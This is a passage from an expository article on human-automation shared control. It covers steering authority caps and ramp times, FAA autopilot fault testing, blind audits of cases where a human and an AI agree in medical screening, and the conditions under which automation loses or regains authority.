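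Designers can shorten the ramp or cap the automation's share of control. In this table, the cap is 40%, so there is half as much authority to return:

| Design | Detection | Reaction | Ramp | Total | Distance at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | 2.5 s | 35 m |
| Faster ramp | 0.5 s | 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.7 s | 24 m |
| Cap of 40% | 0.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | 28 m |
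| Both | 0.5 s | 1 s | 0.1 s | 1.6 s | 22 m |

A faster ramp makes the steering more abrupt. If the driver steers 6° left and the automation steers 4° right, the combined command swings 8° in 0.2 seconds instead of one second as authority returns to the driver. An accidental tug on the wheel would also cut off the assistance five times as fast.

The cap also helps because, at 40%, the car already steers 2° left before the ramp begins. But it weakens the automation when the driver has missed something. In the earlier obstacle example, the car had to steer at least 3° to get past. If the automation steers 5° and the driver steers straight on, an 80% share for the automation turns the car 4°, enough to clear the obstacle. With a 40% share, the car steers only 2° and hits the obstacle.

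### Testing with faults on both sides

US rules for large aircraft (*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*) already require that an autopilot malfunction not create hazardous loads or deviations, assuming that the pilot starts to correct it within a reasonable time. Under FAA guidance, testers check that assumption by inserting a fault under the most critical flight conditions and assessing how the pilot recognises it, how quickly they react and whether they recover. The guidance also covers foreseeable pilot errors, such as selecting the wrong approach speed.

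A reviewer of a scheme based on agreement could ask for trials of all four combinations:

| | Automation sound | Automation faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human aware of the hazard** | How often do they conflict needlessly? | Does the human override in time? |
| **Human unaware of the hazard** | Does the automation keep enough authority to help? | How bad is the outcome, and does another safeguard work? |

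*Who's the Boss?* tested every combination except the last. The FAA asks manufacturers to analyse faults with a common cause, but this analysis covers equipment failures, not mistakes that a pilot and an autopilot both make.

Testers also need to see what happens when people fight the automation. Instructors teach that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time. Yet AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) describes incidents in which pilots grabbed the controls while the autopilot was on. In one, the aircraft pitched so sharply that it reached 2.3 g, and four people in the cabin were injured. Under the FAA's current guidance, test pilots push against the autopilot, applying the force faster each time, and then let go. They also apply force too light to disconnect the autopilot and check how the automatic trim responds. An equivalent test for a car would show whether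 the system ignores a driver who resists it only lightly.

Designers can look for some failures before they involve any people. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) reduces a simulation of a driver's thinking to a 13-state model, then treats driving on a single-lane road as a game against the driver model, the car in front and sensor errors. Software searched for a strategy that prevents a collision whatever the driver model, the other car and the sensors do. It found one that leaves the driver alone, gives a hint or brakes, depending on the risk. If no such strategy exists, the automation needs more power to act or a better model of the driver. The guarantee covers only behaviour the model includes, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not yet applied their planned method for refining the model.

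### Re-examining cases where both agree

Checking only the conflicts makes both the human and the automation look more accurate than they are. In the two-judge model with shared errors, it would reveal only 10 of the automation's 50 errors and 60 of the human's 100, so the automation would appear to be wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* against assuming that two tests are correct whenever they agree. Researchers comparing a new test with an imperfect existing one sometimes make this assumption and use a third test only to settle the disagreements. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy from the disagreements alone. Researchers also have to check at least some of the agreed cases against a reference standard, which is the best available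 way of establishing the truth.

US federal regulations (eCFR) require a check of this kind in cervical cancer screening. Laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners have judged negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients with a higher risk of cancer. They must finish the review before reporting the results, so they can still correct mistakes. A breast-screening service could do the same with mammograms that a human and an AI have both cleared.

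The re-examination should be blind. A reviewer who sees only cleared images knows that two readers found nothing, and may look less carefully. Mixing in images of known cancers would help prevent this.

The sample also has to be large enough. In 500 agreed cases from the two-judge model, a reviewer would expect to find about three errors if the human and the automation err independently and about 21 if they share errors, a difference that is easy to detect. Rarer errors need far more cases. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A human reviewer may also miss the same tumours as the original readers, so a screening service still has to follow up women to see who develops cancer.

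### Testing the arbiter and the human's own judgement

An arbiter's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they settle conflicts. In the two-judge model with shared errors, always siding with the human gives the right answer in 90% of all cases but only 14% of conflicts. Reviewers should measure accuracy on conflicts alone and compare it with what simple rules would achieve. The London arbiters' success in overruling the AI looks less impressive by that standard, because most of the AI's flags were false. In a car, a correct decision that comes too late to avoid a crash should count as wrong.

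Reviewers also need to know what the human judged before seeing the machine's answer. The FDA advises against comparing a new test with a procedure that uses the new test's own results, because this tends to overestimate how well the two agree. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that agreement can be overestimated in the same way when people see an AI's answer before giving their own.

A radiologist can record a verdict before seeing the AI's, but a driver using shared control constantly feels the automation's choice through the wheel. The closest equivalent is to have the driver steer alone on some stretches while the automation calculates its commands without applying them. Comparing the driver's steering with those commands would show how often the two agree independently, though the driver would have no assistance during the test.

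### Stating when the automation loses authority

Designers should specify in advance the conditions for withdrawing authority from the automation. One such condition for autopilots is a minimum height for use during an approach. FAA guidance bases this height on how far the aircraft would stray after a significant failure, and manufacturers publish it in the flight manual. The redesigned MCAS loses authority when its two sensors disagree.

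The scheme should also set a condition for regaining authority. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), people who repeatedly fail a proficiency test in cervical screening may not examine slides again until they have had more training and scored at least 90% on a 20-slide test. Software that has lost authority could be given a similar test after an update.

The agreement rate is a poor basis for deciding whether the automation should have authority, because it can rise when the human stops checking or when the human and the automation make more of the same errors. An audit of agreed cases is more informative but can still give the wrong result by chance. Suppose the automation loses authority if an audit of 300 agreed cases finds more than three errors. The automation would fail about 7% of audits if 0.5% of all agreed cases were wrong, and pass about 15% if 2% were wrong. A larger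 audit would make both mistakes less common but would use more of the time the scheme is supposed to save.
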